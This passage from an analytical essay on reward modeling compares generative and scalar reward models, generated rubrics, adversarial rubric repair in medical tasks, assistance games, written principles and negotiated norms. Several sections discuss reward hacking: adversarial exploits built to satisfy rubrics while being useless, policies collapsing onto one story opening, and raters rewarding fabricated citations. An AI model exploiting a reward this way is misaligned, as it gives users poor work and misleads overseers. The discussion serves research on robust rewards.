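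The methods didn't use equal compute either. In figures collected in the survey by Liu and colleagues, generative models took about five times as long as scalar ones, or wrote about 900 tokens where the other model needed one. Sampling 32 judgments multiplies the compute further. A fair comparison would use a much larger scalar model or an ensemble. The DeepSeek team instead compared its model with larger reasoning models, and found that 32 judgments from the 27B model about matched a 671B model on RewardBench. But the larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so the 32 judgments may well have used more compute.

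*Think Twice* (2025) claims more directly that scalar models plateau. Its 14B model, which reasons in two rounds, averaged 84.2 on three benchmarks, while the best scalar model, a 70B one, averaged 78.8. Skywork's 8B scalar model, trained on better-curated data, overtook a scalar model with the same size and RewardBench score as that 70B model. So at least part of the plateau probably came from the training data rather than the lack of reasoning.

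Even a real lead in accuracy may disappear when the reward model is used to train a policy. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3B network on the same preferences. The generative model ranked responses much better but was only marginally better in reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that the generative model learned to compare responses, while reinforcement learning used the probability of its verdict as if it were a measure of quality.

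In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained better story-writing policies in seven of eight matched settings. The immediate judges' policies had peak ratings 126 Elo points higher on average, enough to win about 67% of comparisons. In one run, 50 more training steps raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it worse at training a policy. The immediate judges would have had an even larger advantage if both kinds had used equal computation, because they write much less.

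However, the model that rated the policies was also an immediate judge from the Qwen3 family, and the immediate judges used in training may have shared its biases. A different Qwen3 judge rated stories from the policies they trained higher in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated stories from a policy trained by an immediate judge had the same opening line, which human readers would presumably have disliked. The standard for comparing the two methods therefore has to be independent of both. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the gap.

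Letting a reward model reason before it scores counts as scaling, and so does improving how such a model is trained. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained separate teachers for mathematics, code and safety, and had each teacher correct the same student's written judgments token by token. The student's average accuracy was 4.6% to 5.6% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary training on the same 74,000 preferences, though the three teachers took extra computation. Under ordinary training, adding the safety data had lowered accuracy in mathematics by about 3 points. A plateau in a general-purpose reward model can therefore come from domains interfering with one another.

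### Generated rubrics

A model that writes rubrics takes over part of the judge's work by setting the criteria. *CDRRM* starts from preference pairs with recorded winners. A 235B teacher model examines both responses, quotes the passages that support each criticism, and condenses the differences into a short rubric. *CDRRM* keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the recorded winner. It then trains an 8B model to write such rubrics.

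With the same 8B judge, average accuracy was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% when the rubric writer had trained on rubrics that the teacher produced in one step, and 85.8% with the full method. The quality of the criteria mattered, but more training examples hardly helped. Increasing the rubric writer's training set from 1,000 to 12,000 examples raised the average from 85.6% to 86.0%, and the judge's performance leveled off at 3,000 examples and stayed flat up to 20,000.

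This plateau appears when data is added but the network stays the same size. Using 14B models instead of 8B ones raised the average from 87.0% to 88.3%, so size still helped somewhat. The small number of examples also understates the computation used, because each example contains analysis from a model about 30 times the size of the student. A matched comparison would use the same teacher and the same amount of computation to label pairs for a scalar model, which the published comparison with scalar models doesn't do.

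Generated rubrics count as scaling by the definition used here, and they have the same main weakness. If raters chose a confident answer with a fabricated citation, a rubric that penalizes fabricated citations would score the other response higher, and the filter would discard the rubric for disagreeing with the raters.

### Repairing the reward during training

Rubrics can also change while the policy is learning. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote medical tasks and rubrics from reference texts. Before the policy trained on a task, an adversary wrote an exploit, an answer meant to satisfy the rubric while being as useless as possible. The same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer didn't outscore the exploit by a clear margin, a repair step added criteria that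 only the honest answer satisfied, or penalties that only the exploit incurred. Successful exploits also changed the instructions for writing later tasks.

One task was to explain how to weigh stroke prevention against bleeding in an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric missed an error in the stroke-risk score and an unjustified low dose of a blood thinner. With the repaired rubric, the average reward for the policy's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

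On 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians, the full method scored 53.3 with a 9B policy, compared with 42.4 for a policy trained on unrepaired tasks. Updating the tasks and rubrics from training feedback accounted for 8.2 points of the 10.9-point gain, and the adversary accounted for 2.7. Almost all of the total gain came from writing tasks such as discharge summaries, where the score rose by 39 points. Scores on consultation and research tasks each rose by half a point.

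The adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after the first repair. But the repairs the team adopted cut the exploits' average lead over the honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01. So training can keep helping despite new exploits, as in the repeated rounds that Gao and colleagues calculated.

The gains don't show that repair beats a scaled reward model. The baselines were other ways of writing rubrics, the adversary and the repairs used extra computation, and the final test was also a set of rubrics, scored by a language model. Although the loop used no human labels, it relied on people's medical writing and on the model's version of an honest answer. If the exploit and the honest answer contain the same mistake, no criterion can distinguish them by that mistake.

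Strictly speaking, this method falls outside current reward modeling, because none of its networks learns from recorded human judgments. Developers could apply the same attack and repair to an ordinary reward model and have people label the exploits. That would count as scaling, because it only adds better-chosen labels.

### Assistance games

All the methods above give the policy a score to maximize. In an assistance game, the person knows the goal and the assistant doesn't, but both receive the same reward for achieving it. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does.

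In the case of the tenant whose landlord is keeping the deposit, suppose there is a 70% chance that she wants the money back as fast as possible and a 30% chance that she mainly wants to stay on good terms. Sending the right kind of letter is worth 1, sending the wrong kind is worth −4, and asking her first subtracts 0.1. Sending the more likely letter is worth $0.7-4(0.3)=-0.5$ on average, while asking first is worth 0.9 if she answers accurately. The assistant asks because it is uncertain, without needing a separate reward for asking questions.

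*AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant this way in Minecraft, where it helps a person build a structure without being told the design. Its algorithm extends AlphaZero, the board-game system, by separating predictions about the person from the choice of actions. In a human study, participants needed significantly fewer actions to build with the assistant than alone. The paper also argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the person's true goal and not on their feedback.

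That argument is sound within the game, but it depends on a model of how people behave. Suppose the tenant says she wants to stay on good terms, and that people in her position answer accurately only 80% of the time. The chance that she means it is then

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx 0.63.$$

An assistant with the right model of her will ask again or wait, since sending the friendly letter is worth about −0.84, but an assistant that takes every answer as accurate will send it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't determine which model of human error is right, so assistance games have the same problem.

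Training is also harder outside Minecraft. An experimenter can specify a goal in Minecraft and measure how much of the structure is finished, but nobody can compute the true reward for being honest with one's father. A developer would need a stand-in for that reward, possibly a reward model.

None of the studies described here compares an assistance game with a scaled reward model at equal cost. A fair test could use long conversations in which each user has a private goal and rates the outcome a week later. The reward model should score whole conversations, because raters may well reward useful questions, and a policy trained on those scores could learn to ask them. If the assistance game still pulled ahead as both systems grew, especially for unusual goals, the reason would probably be its explicit uncertainty about what the user wants.

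### Written principles

People can state what they want directly instead of revealing it through choices. A developer writes a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge or revise responses. Anthropic's Constitutional AI introduced this approach in 2022.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested how much principles help a judge. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, a 27B Gemma model scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself and 68.0% with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with the filtered set. But the filter kept principles that had led to the right verdict, so it may have passed on information about the answers. Su and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed set of criteria for each domain, which only the teachers saw during training. The student's accuracy rose by 1.7 points,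 with the largest gain in safety. Its judgments also became 26% longer, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

Someone still has to choose the principles, interpret them and settle conflicts between them. "Be honest" and "avoid needless distress" call for opposite choices in the daughter's case. Detailed criteria leave gaps too. When Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 cases in which the rubric scored a worse answer higher, about a third contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized, and 29% resulted from ambiguous wording.

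An experiment could give two groups of experts the same number of hours. One group would write principles and correct the model's use of them, while the other would compare pairs of responses. At three minutes per comparison, 100 hours would produce 2,000 labels. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about that many. Principles would therefore probably do better at 100 hours, but labels might overtake them at 10,000 or 100,000. If developers then use the principles to label data for a reward model, they are still doing reward modeling, with better labels.

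### Norms agreed by the people affected

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write a letter persuading a tenant to leave before the lease ends. A reward model trained on users' ratings will learn to score persuasive letters highly, because the tenant never rates them. Giving each user a personalized reward model doesn't help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant instead follow norms for its role that the people affected have negotiated. Landlords and tenants might agree, for example, that such a letter must state the tenant's right to stay.

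The method depends on human judgment at every stage. Organizers decide who takes part, participants with more time or confidence may get their way, and someone has to apply the agreed norm to cases that nobody discussed. An agreement can also be unfair to people who did not take part.

An argument supports the proposal, but none of the studies described here compares negotiated norms with a scaled reward model. Choosing a standard for that comparison would be unusually difficult, because users' ratings favor the reward model and measuring compliance with the norm favors the negotiated norm. One solution is to recruit new landlords and tenants, explain the consequences of each letter to them, and report how many people in each group find each letter acceptable.

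The time spent negotiating has to be counted. If 60 people meet for 10 hours each, they use 600 hours, enough for 12,000 comparisons at three minutes each. The reward model should get that many comparisons, with both landlords and tenants rating the letters. If its letters then became as acceptable to both groups as those based on the negotiated norm, the earlier problem would have been the choice of raters. If the negotiated norm still did better, and its lead grew as both methods were given more hours, negotiation would have contributed something that pooled ratings could not.
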